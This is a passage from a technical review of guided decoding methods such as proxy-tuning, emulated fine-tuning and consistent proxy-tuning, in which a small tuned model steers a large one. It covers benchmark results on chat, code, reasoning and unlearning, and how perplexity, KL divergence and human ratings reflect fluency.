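But on ten of these problems, value estimates with larger errors often gave higher accuracy. Golowich and colleagues suspect that sharper scores eliminate more wrong solutions, though they also eliminate some right ones. A better match to the target did not reliably improve the output, as with the reward in the experiments by Hamidieh and colleagues.

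Zhu and Lu analyse Metropolis–Hastings, a correction that works on one text at a time. The program keeps a current text and generates a new one by guided decoding. If the new text has the larger product of totals, the program switches to it. Otherwise, it switches with a probability equal to the new text's product divided by the current text's. In the example, it accepts every move from X to Y but only 52% of moves from Y to X, and in the long run X appears 34.2% of the time. If ε is small enough, each round cuts the remaining error by a roughly constant factor, but it also requires generating another full text.

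### Value models trained on the large model's continuations

With a better value function, choosing token by token could match the target distribution. Zhao and colleagues show that the ideal value of a partial text is its average final score over the large model's own continuations. This average is 0.52 for X and 1 for the other opening. Multiplying the large model's probability of 0.5 for each opening by these averages and renormalising gives X its target probability of 0.342, so the program can generate a single text without using particles.

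Nobody can compute the average exactly for long texts, so developers train a network to estimate it. The most direct way is to sample continuations from the large model, score each finished text with the small pair, and train the network to predict the score from the unfinished text. FUDGE's classifier works on the same principle but predicts a property such as rhyme instead of the score. Another approach trains the network so that the value of each partial text matches the average value one token later. Zhao and colleagues introduced a contrastive method, which raises the values of partial texts from samples of the target and lowers values that the current network sets too high. When exact samples of the target are not available, sequential Monte Carlo supplies approximate ones.

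Tests of these methods used small models, with classifiers providing the score. For toxic stories from a 33-million-parameter model, the KL divergence from the target was 1.11 with the contrastive method and 3.24 with FUDGE's method, compared with 0.98 for direct training with reinforcement learning. For one-star product reviews from GPT-2 Medium, the contrastive method had a lower divergence than reinforcement learning (0.55 compared with 1.04). It did much worse than the best directly trained model at filling in a passage before a given continuation (23.9 compared with 13.3). In a stricter version of the toxicity test, resampling made no difference once the program drew tokens using the learned values.

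Training a value model requires many samples from the large model, and the result works only with that large model and that small pair. This loses much of the convenience of using a ready-made pair. Consistent proxy tuning, which trains the small tuned model as part of the three-model sum, has a similar drawback. But it fits the token-by-token distribution that the decoder uses, which avoids the mismatch with a text-level target.

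## How well guidance replaces tuning the large model, and when it fails

The decoder only approximates the target distribution, which itself only approximates what direct tuning would produce. To test how much this matters, researchers usually take a model family with untuned and tuned versions at several sizes. They steer a large untuned model with a small untuned and tuned pair, then compare it with the large tuned model.

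### The proxy-tuning benchmarks

Liu and colleagues made the first broad comparison of this kind in January 2024, with proxy-tuning. They steered the untuned Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters (13B and 70B) and always subtracted the untuned 7B model's logits. The small tuned model was Meta's 7B chat model for following instructions and CodeLlama-7B-Python for programming. Meta made CodeLlama-7B-Python by training Llama 2 7B further on general code and then on Python. For two narrow tasks, Liu and colleagues tuned the 7B model themselves, on 88,000 trivia questions or 7,500 arithmetic word problems.

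All scores in the table are percentages, and higher is better except on ToxiGen.

| Test | 7B tuned, alone | 13B untuned | 13B guided | 13B directly tuned | 70B untuned | 70B guided | 70B directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chat tuning* | | | | | | | |
| AlpacaFarm | 82.5 | 2.1 | 83.4 | 87.3 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM | 23.0 | 6.6 | 26.4 | 32.4 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen | 0.0 | 70.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
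| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 38.6 | 57.4 | 61.6 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 81.3 | 49.1 | 82.0 | 80.4 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| *Code tuning* | | | | | | | |
| CodexEval | 68.9 | 33.7 | 65.7 | 78.6 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| DS-1000 | 53.6 | 26.2 | 42.8 | 56.9 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| *Tuning for one task* | | | | | | | |
| TriviaQA | 55.8 | 36.8 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
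| GSM | 40.6 | 6.6 | 43.9 | 51.0 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |

AlpacaFarm consists of open-ended requests, and the score is a win rate against a reference model's answers. GSM is the set of word problems described earlier. ToxiGen measures how often a model continues a list of hateful statements with more hateful text. TruthfulQA consists of misleading questions, and a written answer must be both true and informative to count. The two code tests require Python programs and measure the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes automatic checks.

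Liu and colleagues report that, across the five chat tests, guidance closed an average of 91.1% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned models at 13B, and 88.1% at 70B. (Averages calculated from the rounded scores in the table are within a point of these.) The 70B results vary widely by test. Guidance closed 97% of the gap on AlpacaFarm, 65% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA and 53% on GSM.

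On written TruthfulQA answers, the figure is 121%, because the guided model beat the chat model. Its answers were true 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the chat model, but were informative slightly less often. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning may damage some of a model's knowledge, while guidance doesn't change the model's weights. However, the 7B chat model also beat the 70B chat model on this test, and a 7B model presumably knows less. Part of the guided model's advantage may therefore come from the small model's way of answering, such as challenging the premise of a misleading question.

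### What the small tuned model achieves alone

Untuned models are a very low baseline because they often fail to address the question. By the same measure, the 7B chat model alone would close about 87% of the gap for the 13B model and 76% for the 70B model. Guidance adds about 5 percentage points for the 13B model and 11 for the 70B model.

Anyone who can run guided decoding already has the small tuned model and could run it alone with far less compute. A more demanding measure therefore starts from that model's score and counts how much of the gap to the large tuned model guidance closes, as Burns and colleagues do. For the 70B model, guidance closes 70% of the gap on AlpacaFarm, 31% on GSM and 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. For the 13B model, the figures are 19%, 36% and 26%. The small pair provides most of the chatbot behavior, and the large model's extra ability comes through only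 partly.

Results are better when the small model's tuning matches the task. With the pair tuned on word problems, the guided 70B model solved 53.9% of them, compared with 32.0% with the chat pair and 51.8% for the 70B chat model. On TriviaQA, which mainly tests stored facts, the guided 70B model scored 62.7%, almost the same as the directly tuned model's 63.1%. But the 13B model added almost nothing on this test. With guidance it scored 55.9%, compared with 55.8% for the small tuned model alone and 59.5% for the directly tuned 13B model. Liu and colleagues report that, averaged over the two tasks, guidance closed 84.0% of the gap for the 13B model and 86.9% for the 70B model.

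Guidance worked worst on code. It improved both untuned models, but in three of the four comparisons the guided model scored below the 7B code model alone. The exception was CodexEval at 70B, where the guided model scored 70.7% and the 7B code model 68.9%. Liu and colleagues suspect that larger general pretraining adds little to a specialised model, but that can't be the whole explanation, because direct code training gave much higher CodexEval scores at larger sizes (68.9% at 7B, 78.6% at 13B and 89.2% at 70B). Guidance probably fails here because code training teaches a great deal of new material, and the offset contains only what a 7B model learned from it.

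### Knowledge and helpfulness

Mitchell and colleagues used the more demanding baseline three months before proxy-tuning appeared. Their experiments with emulated fine-tuning measured performance on a scale where 0 is the small tuned model and 1 is the large directly tuned model. They tested Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon, an open model family with up to 180 billion parameters. They used 256 everyday prompts from a set of conversations collected by Anthropic and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

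Each prompt went to four systems. Two were the small and large tuned models. The third, called up-scaling, was ordinary guided decoding, with a large untuned model steered by a small pair. The fourth, down-scaling, reversed the roles and added a large pair's offset to a small untuned model. Down-scaling separates the effect of large-scale tuning from that of large-scale pretraining, but it has little practical use, since anyone who has the large tuned model can run it directly.

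GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer and estimated the probability that a critical user would be satisfied. On average, up-scaling closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large tuned models. It improved helpfulness less, while down-scaling improved helpfulness more than factual accuracy. This fits the proxy-tuning results on trivia, where a 70B model guided by the right pair of small models nearly matched direct tuning.

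These figures depend heavily on GPT-4's judgment. Mitchell and colleagues compared it with crowdworkers on 100 answers, about half of which contained an error according to GPT-4. The crowdworkers agreed with GPT-4 on whether an answer had any errors only 61% of the time, when random guessing would have given about 50%. The researchers then checked 30 of the disagreements themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. GPT-4 was probably the better judge, but the check was small and not independent. The Llama 1 comparison also mixed model sizes, with a guided 65B model against a tuned 33B one, because no tuned 65B model existed.

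### Reasoning

More recent experiments try to transfer reasoning. Developers often use reinforcement learning to train reasoning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, and training raises the probability of the successful attempts. This is very expensive for large models, so it would be useful to train only a small one.

*RAST* starts from the hypothesis that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has, and therefore changes models of different sizes in similar ways. Its main experiments use Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, which were already available in several sizes with reinforcement learning applied. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, with a guidance strength of 1.

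| Test | 32B untuned | Guided by 1.5B pair | Guided by 7B pair | Guided by 14B pair | 32B directly tuned | 14B tuned, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 68.6 | 73.7 | 79.0 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 78.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 12.5 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 27.6 | 14.4 |
| AMC | 52.5 | 54.7 | 58.4 | 65.2 | 69.6 | 58.7 |
| Minerva | 21.0 | 25.1 | 32.0 | 34.2 | 33.6 | 32.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.1 | 36.7 | 41.7 | 43.5 | 44.9 | 42.9 |
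| GSM8K | 93.1 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 94.6 |

On average, guidance closed 85% of the gap with the 14B pair, 63% with the 7B pair and about 27% with the 1.5B pair. The 1.5B result may understate what that pair can do, because its tuned model was trained with a different prompt format. The guided model also beat the small tuned model on all six tests, by 0.6 to 6.5 points with the 14B pair and by 0.8 to 6.1 points with the 7B pair. On code, guided models had mostly failed to beat the small tuned model.

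The 7B pair closed more of the gap for a 14B model (84%) than for the 32B model, and *RAST* suggests that a large difference in capability may hinder transfer. The guided 32B model still scored higher than the guided 14B model on every test.

Some of the gap figures depend on an uncertain baseline. *RAST* reports the untuned models' accuracy from one greedy answer per problem, but the guided models' accuracy as an average over 32 sampled answers. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the untuned model's 3.3% is a single correct answer. The same model averaged 14.6% over eight sampled answers per problem in other experiments, described below. With that baseline, the 14B pair would have closed 28% of the AIME gap instead of 62%. This correction is rough because the two sets of experiments also used different settings.

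*RAST* also reports that the guided 32B model did at least as well as the directly tuned one on all six tests when each model sampled several answers per problem and one correct answer was enough. Earlier research had found that reinforcement learning can reduce the variety of a model's answers, which makes extra attempts less useful. Combining three models may restore some of that variety.

The method also helped outside the Qwen mathematics tests, though the comparisons are weaker. An 8B pair raised Llama 3.1 70B from 56.1% to 82.2% on GSM8K and from 26.2% to 33.1% on MATH500. Gains on the other four tests were 1.2 to 4.4 points. *RAST* notes that the problems used to train the small model came from the same sources as GSM8K and MATH500, which may explain the larger gains there. There was no directly tuned 70B model for comparison. On three code tests, a 7B pair raised a 14B model's average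 from 62.1% to 66.5%, but *RAST* does not report the small tuned model's own scores.

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, attempted a harder transfer. Their small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had been tuned on long solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. These solutions can run to thousands of tokens, and in them R1 often checks its work, abandons an approach and starts again. The untuned Qwen2.5-32B rarely writes this way. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem, with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

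| Test | 1.5B tuned, alone | 32B untuned | 32B guided | 32B directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest problems | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 75.4 |

The guided model beat both of its components on every test, although on AIME 2025 its lead over the small tuned model was only 0.4 points. Guidance closed 30% of the average gap to the directly tuned model, which is from the same series as the small tuned model. Zhang and colleagues also report 45%, but that figure uses a weaker 32B model for comparison, which other researchers had tuned on only 1,000 examples.

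The 30% is close to the 27% that the 1.5B pair achieved in *RAST*, where the large model was also about 21 times the size of the small one. The size of the small pair seems to matter here too, since replacing the 1.5B pair with a 7B pair raised accuracy from 22.5% to 35.8% on AIME 2024 and from 62.2% to 69.9% on AMC. Zhang and colleagues do not give the 7B model's own scores, so it is unclear how much of this improvement needed the 32B model.

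A pair of 1.5B models that differed only in additional reinforcement learning also steered a 32B model that was already good at reasoning. On AIME 2024, the small tuned model scored 30.0% and the large model scored 45.8%, yet guidance raised the large model's score to 47.5%. On AIME 2025, guidance raised it from 35.0% to 37.9%. Weak-to-strong guidance is meant to work this way, because the change made by tuning a small model can help a large model that is much better overall. The evidence is thin, though, because each test had 30 problems with eight answers per problem, so the gains amount to four and seven more correct answers out of 240.

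Longer answers alone don't produce these gains. Zhang and colleagues tried forcing the large model to continue whenever it was about to stop and, separately, adding a long worked solution to the prompt. Both methods lengthened the answers, but accuracy was generally lower than with guidance and sometimes lower than with no intervention.

Guidance can also push a model into long reasoning that it cannot complete. In one problem, players take one or four tokens from a pile. The guided model correctly worked out that 21 tokens is a winning position, then listed 21 among the losing positions. This error obscured the pattern needed to solve the problem, so the model went back to checking every pile size in turn. On a geometry problem, the model lacked the key idea and repeated the same derivation for more than 1,000 tokens before guessing. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to the small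 model's tendency to keep going combined with the limits of the large model's knowledge.

### Removing knowledge of later events

The same arithmetic can suppress knowledge. In finance, analysts test a forecasting method by applying it to past data. If the method uses a language model, the model's training data may include what happened next, which would make the method look better than it is. Training a new large model only on text from before the relevant date would solve this problem, called look-ahead bias, but cost far too much.

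*A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (Merchant and Levy, 2025) proposes divergence decoding, which uses one small model tuned on the information to forget and another tuned on similar information to retain. The first version uses the usual formula, with the retain model's logits minus the forget model's as the offset. The second version ranks tokens by how much higher the forget model scores them than the retain model does, and bans the top *k*. Banning tokens avoids the assumption that logit differences carry over in proportion from small models to large ones.

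One test of the method used Google's Gemma 3 27B, with two tuned copies of the 4B model as guides. From 294 large American mergers, the researchers kept 41 that the 27B model reliably recalled and the 4B model did not. They split these into two sets and tuned the forget model on one set at a time. They then asked the guided model which companies a given firm might buy, as if it were the end of the year before the merger. With both versions of the method, the model named the actual target significantly less often. The model retained its other knowledge well. Its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, was 77.94% without guidance, 77.58% with the usual formula at a strength of 2, and 75.09% with the ban on the top 250 tokens.

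Merchant and Levy also tested their method on a news benchmark for forgetting. They used pairs of 1.3B models and pairs of trigram models, which predict each word from counts of three-word sequences and need much less compute. Their method matched or beat earlier ones. The trigram models were better at suppressing exact wording and somewhat worse at suppressing facts that a question expresses in different words. However, they chose the strength and *k* that brought the results closest to those of a model retrained without the news articles, which would not be available in practice.

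The merger test also favoured the method. Merchant and Levy removed mergers that the 4B model already knew about, because further tuning on them changes little and leaves the offset too weak to suppress them. A real financial test would also require the forget model to learn every relevant event after the cutoff date, far more than a few dozen mergers.

Differences in formatting between the two small models also caused trouble. After the "1." that begins a list, for instance, one may predict a company's name and the other a stock symbol. The offset then mostly reflects this difference in format. Merchant and Levy reduced the problem by tuning both small models on questions and answers written by the large model.

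### How guidance can do worse than either model alone

*Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning*, a workshop paper at ICLR 2026, reports that proxy-tuning can do worse than either the large model or the small tuned model alone when the two models' pretrained knowledge differs significantly.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Small untuned model | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
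| Small tuned model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Ratio, tuned to untuned | 0.625 | 4 | 1 |
| Guided distribution, α = 1 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.02 |

The large model and the small tuned model both rank A first, but the guided model strongly prefers B. The small untuned model was overconfident about A, and tuning corrected this by making B four times as likely. The large model was not overconfident about A, so the same correction shifts it much too far toward B. The offset describes how tuning changed the small model, and it can be wrong for a model whose original probabilities were different.

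*CPT* reports failures on standard benchmarks, with Llama 2 7B as the small model and Llama 2 13B as the large one. The small model was tuned separately for each test.

| Test | 7B tuned, alone | 13B untuned | 13B, ordinary proxy-tuning | 13B, consistent proxy-tuning | 13B directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.03 | 36.76 | 61.52 | 62.79 | 66.58 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 47.16 | 53.85 | 50.17 | 55.85 | 66.22 |
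| CommonsenseQA | 75.84 | 35.71 | 74.04 | 76.41 | 81.90 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 81.50 | 70.95 | 79.19 | 82.26 | 84.65 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 68.99 | 67.96 | 68.22 | 69.77 | 68.99 |
| AG News (topics) | 90.21 | 64.15 | 90.34 | 90.91 | 90.65 |
| Average | 70.62 | 54.89 | 70.58 | 72.99 | 76.49 |

Ordinary proxy-tuning closed 73% of the average gap, but the small tuned model did just as well on its own and scored higher than the guided model on three of the six tests. On ARC-Challenge, guidance lowered the large model's accuracy from 53.85% to 50.17%. The untuned 13B model was already better at this test than the tuned 7B model, so it had little to gain from the smaller model's guidance.

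### Training the small model for its role

Consistent proxy-tuning, the method that *CPT* introduces, deals with this problem by training the small model inside the three-model sum. It starts with two copies of the small untuned model and keeps one of them fixed. For each training example, it works as follows:

1. Run the large model, the fixed small copy and the trainable small copy on the same text.
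2. Add the trainable copy's logits to the large model's and subtract the fixed copy's.
3. Apply softmax and calculate the training error, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token.
4. Adjust the trainable copy's weights to reduce this error, leaving the other two models unchanged.

At the start of training, the two small copies cancel, so the combination gives the large model's own distribution. Training pushes up the correct token's logit with a strength of one minus the token's current probability. Suppose the large model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 and the small untuned model gives it 0.3. Ordinary tuning uses only the small model's probability, so it starts with a push of 0.7, while consistent proxy-tuning starts with a push of 0.1 because it uses the combination's probability. In the example with A, B and C, if the large model's probabilities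 matched the training data, the average push would be zero and the offset would stay at zero.

The method can also scale the difference between the large model's logits and the fixed copy's. A scale factor of 0 during training and 1 during decoding gives ordinary proxy-tuning. When training included the full difference, the guided model beat the small tuned model on all six tests, and the share of the gap closed rose from 73% to 84%. The margin over the small tuned model was less than a point on four of the tests, so most of the benefit came from TriviaQA and ARC-Challenge. On ARC-Challenge, the guided model now beat the untuned large model by two points but was still more than ten points below direct tuning. In image classification, the same technique beat ordinary proxy-tuning by an average of 1.24 points over eight datasets.

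If the large model is behind a paid interface, running it on every training example takes many queries. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) needs far fewer because it trains the small model with a Gaussian process that approximates the large model. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from a limited number of known values, which here come from queries to the large model. It predicts the value for a new input by giving the most weight to similar known inputs, and it also calculates how uncertain the prediction is. The risk is that the small model learns to correct errors that the Gaussian process makes but the large model does not.

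Developers sometimes have no access to the large model during training. For example, private data may have to stay on a phone, while the large model runs on a remote server and becomes available only once the system is in use. Intermediate proxy tuning, described in the ICLR workshop paper, instead guides the small model's training with an intermediate model, so the small model can learn to work as part of a combination before it is paired with the large one. This should help to the extent that the intermediate model resembles the large one in the ways that matter for the task. In tests on language modelling, topic classification and question answering, the method improved accuracy by up to 5% and lowered perplexity by up to 6 points compared with ordinary proxy-tuning.

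Zhang and colleagues used the large model's answers instead of its scores. They sampled solutions to mathematics problems from both the large model and the small tuned one, checked which were correct, and paired solutions where only one model was right. Pairs where only the large model was right teach the small model not to spoil good answers, and pairs where only the small model was right teach it to steer more strongly where the large model needs help. They trained the small model on 10,000 such pairs with direct preference optimization, the comparison-based tuning method described earlier.

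The extra training raised the guided model's average over the six reasoning tests from 42.5% to 43.5%. It helped on three of the four mathematics tests and slightly on science, but accuracy on code fell from 54.1% to 52.4%, probably because all the training pairs came from mathematics. The training had to include both cases where the small model was right and cases where the large model was right. On AMC 2023, training on both raised the guided score from 62.2% to 63.7%. Training only on cases where the small model was right lowered it to 57.2%, the same as the large model scored without guidance, and training only on cases where the large model was right lowered it to 51.9%.

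## What guidance does to fluency and likelihood

Most of the benchmarks in the previous section check whether an answer is right and show little about how the text reads. Researchers can score guided text with the untuned large model, which shows how far guidance has moved the output from what that model would have written. They can also score it with a directly tuned model or an independent one, which shows how typical the text is of what that other model would write. Neither score measures fluency directly, so people have to read the text to judge it.

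### Likelihood under the untuned large model

In the earlier example with tokens A, B and C, the large model's probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the small pair favoured B. The table gives the perplexity of tokens drawn from the guided distribution. For the directly tuned model, the table uses probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, which the large model would have if it learned to reproduce the sample answers exactly.

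| Guidance strength α | Perplexity under the untuned large model | Perplexity under the directly tuned model | KL divergence from the untuned large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.45 | 3.68 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 3.07 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 3.12 | 2.53 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 3.47 | 1.89 | 0.66 |

Perplexity under the large model rises because guidance shifts probability to B, to which the large model assigns only half the probability of A. Perplexity will usually rise when guidance changes a model's behaviour, because guidance would have little effect if the large model already gave the wanted tokens a high probability. A moderate rise is therefore no evidence that the text has become worse.

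The KL divergence follows directly from the guidance formula. For any token, the logarithm of its guided probability divided by its original one is α times the offset, minus log Z, where Z is the total at that step before renormalising. Averaging over the guided distribution gives

KL divergence = α × average offset − log Z

With α at 1, the average offset is 0.085 and log Z is −0.145, so the divergence is 0.23 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The log of the perplexity equals this divergence plus the entropy of the guided distribution, which measures how widely the distribution spreads its probability. The entropy rises only from 0.90 to 0.91, so nearly all of the rise in perplexity comes from the divergence.

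Guidance can also lower perplexity. Setting α to −1 steers towards A, which was already more likely under the large model. Perplexity under the large model drops to 1.97, although the distribution has moved by 0.15 nats. The divergence is the better measure of how much guidance has changed the distribution, because it can never be negative. A fall in perplexity may only mean that guidance has made the large model's most likely tokens even more likely.

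For small values of α, the divergence is about half of α squared times the variance of the offsets under the large model. Doubling α therefore roughly quadruples the divergence, as it does between 0.5 and 1 in the table. Divergences add up across steps, so a text with 100 steps like this one would have a total of 23 nats. A typical guided text would then be about ten billion times as likely under guidance as under the large model alone.

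Under the directly tuned model, by contrast, the output's perplexity falls from 3.68 to 2.53 when α is 1, because guidance makes the output more like that model's own. When α is 2, it falls to 1.89, which is lower than the 2.23 that the tuned model's own samples would get. Lower perplexity is not always better, even under the model that researchers want to imitate. Here it is a sign of too much guidance, since the guided model picks B 82% of the time and the tuned model only 70%.

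### Why rare tokens cause trouble

These changes are intended, but guidance can also produce text that nobody wants. The main cause is the ratio between two very small probabilities.

Suppose an unsuitable token has a probability of 0.00001 in the small untuned model and 0.001 in the small tuned one. The token is very unlikely in both, yet guidance at a strength of 1 multiplies its probability in the large model by 100 before renormalization. If that probability was 0.001, and the other tokens' tuned-to-untuned ratios average out to 1, it rises to about 1 in 11. With one such token at every step, a 20-token sample would avoid them all only 15% of the time.

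Training does little to prevent such errors. Moving a probability of 0.001 to a wrong token adds only about 0.001 to the small tuned model's training error, whereas a model with a perplexity of 4 has an average error of 1.39. The small model can therefore be a good language model and still give unreliable probability ratios for rare tokens, which hardly matters unless decoding uses those ratios.

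Higher strengths make this much worse. Suppose the large model spreads 5% of its probability over thousands of unsuitable tokens, and the small pair's offsets for them are normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. These errors do not cancel, because an offset of 2 multiplies a token's probability by 7.4, while an offset of −2 can remove no more than the token had. If the offsets for all other tokens are zero, the unsuitable tokens' share rises to 8% at a strength of 1, 28% at 2 and 83% at 3.

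Greedy decoding hides much of the problem because a token with a 1-in-11 chance almost never ranks first. Proxy-tuning's chat-tuning benchmarks used greedy decoding, so their good results do not show that sampled text would be equally good.

### Cut-offs for unlikely tokens

Contrastive decoding can produce very poor text if improbable tokens aren't excluded. Li and colleagues used a plausibility cut-off to exclude tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. When they removed it, perplexity rose from 17.77 to about 200,000, and the score on MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of texts resembles human writing, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

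Guided decoding is less exposed to this problem because the large model's log-probability remains in the sum. The nonsense token "NetMessage" would start with a probability of three in a billion, and multiplying that by the ratio of its two probabilities, about 37,500, would raise it to only about one in 9,000. But much smaller errors can cause problems for tokens that start at one in a thousand.

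A cut-off of one tenth also limits the loss of likelihood. At any step, the chosen token's log-probability under the large model can be at most 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) below that of the most likely token. The probability a token needs to pass rises with that of the top token. When the large model gives one token a probability of 0.95, no other token can pass, and guidance has no effect at that step. When the top token has a probability of only 0.05, any token above 0.005 remains available.

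In DExperts, Liu and colleagues instead kept only the smallest set of tokens that together held 90% of the large model's probability. Either method can block a token that the tuning was supposed to introduce.

Mitchell and colleagues avoided this with their filter for emulated fine-tuning, which uses the small tuned model's probabilities to select the tokens that need protection. In the example above, the small tuned model's probability of 0.001 would probably put the unsuitable token outside its most likely 95%. The filter would then discard the large model's higher estimate and leave the token with a weight of 0.001, instead of the 0.1 it gets from unfiltered guidance. A new format that the small model had learned would pass the filter, because the small tuned model would give it a high probability.

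Filtering out rare tokens had little measured benefit. The 95% setting reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per answer, or about one fewer error in every 90 answers, and the stricter settings increased errors. Helpfulness stayed between 66.8 and 67.2. If rare tokens had been causing many of the errors, the stricter filters should also have helped, so the improvement at 95% may be chance. Mitchell and colleagues sampled at the models' normal temperature without other restrictions, and the unfiltered system was already fairly accurate. Rare tokens therefore seem to be a modest problem at a strength of 1 when the models belong to the same family. The test did not cover higher strengths.

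### Perplexity and human ratings

DExperts (2021) remains useful because Liu and colleagues both measured perplexity and asked people to rate the text. They steered GPT-2 Large but computed perplexity with GPT-2 XL, a larger relative, so their figures show likelihood under a similar model rather than under GPT-2 Large itself.

In the toxicity experiments, direct training raised perplexity almost as much as guidance did. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on the least toxic 2% of a collection of web pages, perplexity rose from 25 to 31, compared with 32 under guidance by the largest pair. Training reduced toxicity much less, and 36% of prompts still produced at least one toxic continuation, compared with 13% under guidance. The two methods used different training data, so this is a rough comparison, but it suggests that much of the rise under guidance was a normal effect of changing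 a model's behaviour.

Human raters found guided text as fluent as text from unguided GPT-2. Liu and colleagues took 120 prompts, paired two guided continuations of each with two unguided ones, and asked three people to judge every pair. The raters picked the guided text as less toxic 10% more often than they picked the unguided text.

Steering towards positive sentiment needed a higher strength and raised perplexity further.

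| System | Positive continuations of neutral prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unguided | 50.0% | 29.3 |
| GPT-2 Large, directly trained on positive web pages | 77.2% | 30.5 |
| Model tuned on positive film reviews, alone | 79.8% | 64.3 |
| GPT-2 Large, guided by the largest pair | 94.5% | 45.8 |
| GPT-2 Large, guided by the smallest pair | 94.6% | 42.1 |

The model tuned on film reviews has the highest perplexity because it tends to steer every text towards films. Guidance avoids much of this because the two review models share this bias, so it mostly cancels out. Direct training kept perplexity low but changed the sentiment less. A smaller guiding pair gave slightly lower perplexity here but higher perplexity in the toxicity experiments, so pair size had no consistent effect.

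The human ratings again differed from the perplexity scores. When Liu and colleagues steered negative prompts towards positive endings, raters found the guided text more fluent than unguided GPT-2's and more relevant to the prompt, even though its perplexity was about 50% higher. However, the continuations in these experiments had at most 20 tokens, which leaves little room for the text to become incoherent or repetitive. Raters might have judged several paragraphs differently.

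Evidence for the later chat models is more informal. In the proxy-tuning experiments, Liu and colleagues describe the guided answers as "completely fluent", based on their own reading of sample outputs. The AlpacaFarm win rates support this, since a judge would be unlikely to prefer broken prose in 88% of comparisons, though the rates also reflect everything else that makes an answer good.

### Where perplexity misleads

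Perplexity can also improve when text gets worse, most obviously when the text repeats itself. Once a sentence has appeared several times, a language model gives each word of the next repetition a very high probability. Li and colleagues measured this on passages from Wikipedia. The table gives the average log-probabilities, the corresponding perplexities and the contrastive score, which is the difference between the large and small models' log-probabilities.

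| Text | Average log-probability per token | Equivalent perplexity | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive text | −0.79 | 2.2 | 0.21 |
| Text sampled from the model | −2.93 | 18.7 | 0.59 |
| Human reference text | −3.20 | 24.5 | 0.62 |

The repetitive text has by far the lowest perplexity of the three, and the human text has the highest. The contrastive score reverses the order, because the small model assigns repetition almost as high a probability as the large one does. If guidance pushed a model into a loop, the perplexity of its output would fall, and a researcher who looked only at perplexity would report better fluency.

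Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, found the same weakness when they compared other ways to control a model: prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which alters a model's internal values while it runs. They did not test logit offsets, but their findings about measurement apply to any generated text. The models had to write about a chosen concept, such as a colour, in response to general requests like "Tell a story". When activation steering succeeded, the text usually became much less fluent, partly because the models repeated themselves within a single answer.

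Macocco and colleagues conclude that perplexity alone is an unreliable measure of quality, because repetition and sentence length can skew it. A much simpler measure, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words (the type-token ratio), tracked fluency more closely. They measured fluency with a 32-billion-parameter model that rated each text from 0 to 2. To check the model's ratings, they rated about 1,200 texts themselves without knowing which method had produced them, and gave the same fluency score as the model in about 85% of cases.

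The type-token ratio doesn't detect gibberish, because random words rarely repeat. When Li and colleagues removed their cut-off, contrastive decoding produced gibberish, yet its score on a similar measure of variety rose from 0.89 to a perfect 1.0. Perplexity detects gibberish but misses the loops that measures of variety detect, so it makes sense to report both. The type-token ratio also falls naturally as texts get longer and common words recur, which matters for guided decoding because a chat-tuned pair can make answers much longer.

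### How strong guidance can be

The best strength depends on the task and on which side effects matter. In DExperts, Liu and colleagues tried values between −3.4 and 3.4 for sentiment and found a smooth trade-off between sentiment control and perplexity. They chose ±3.2 because, around that point, sentiment began to improve less for each further loss of fluency.

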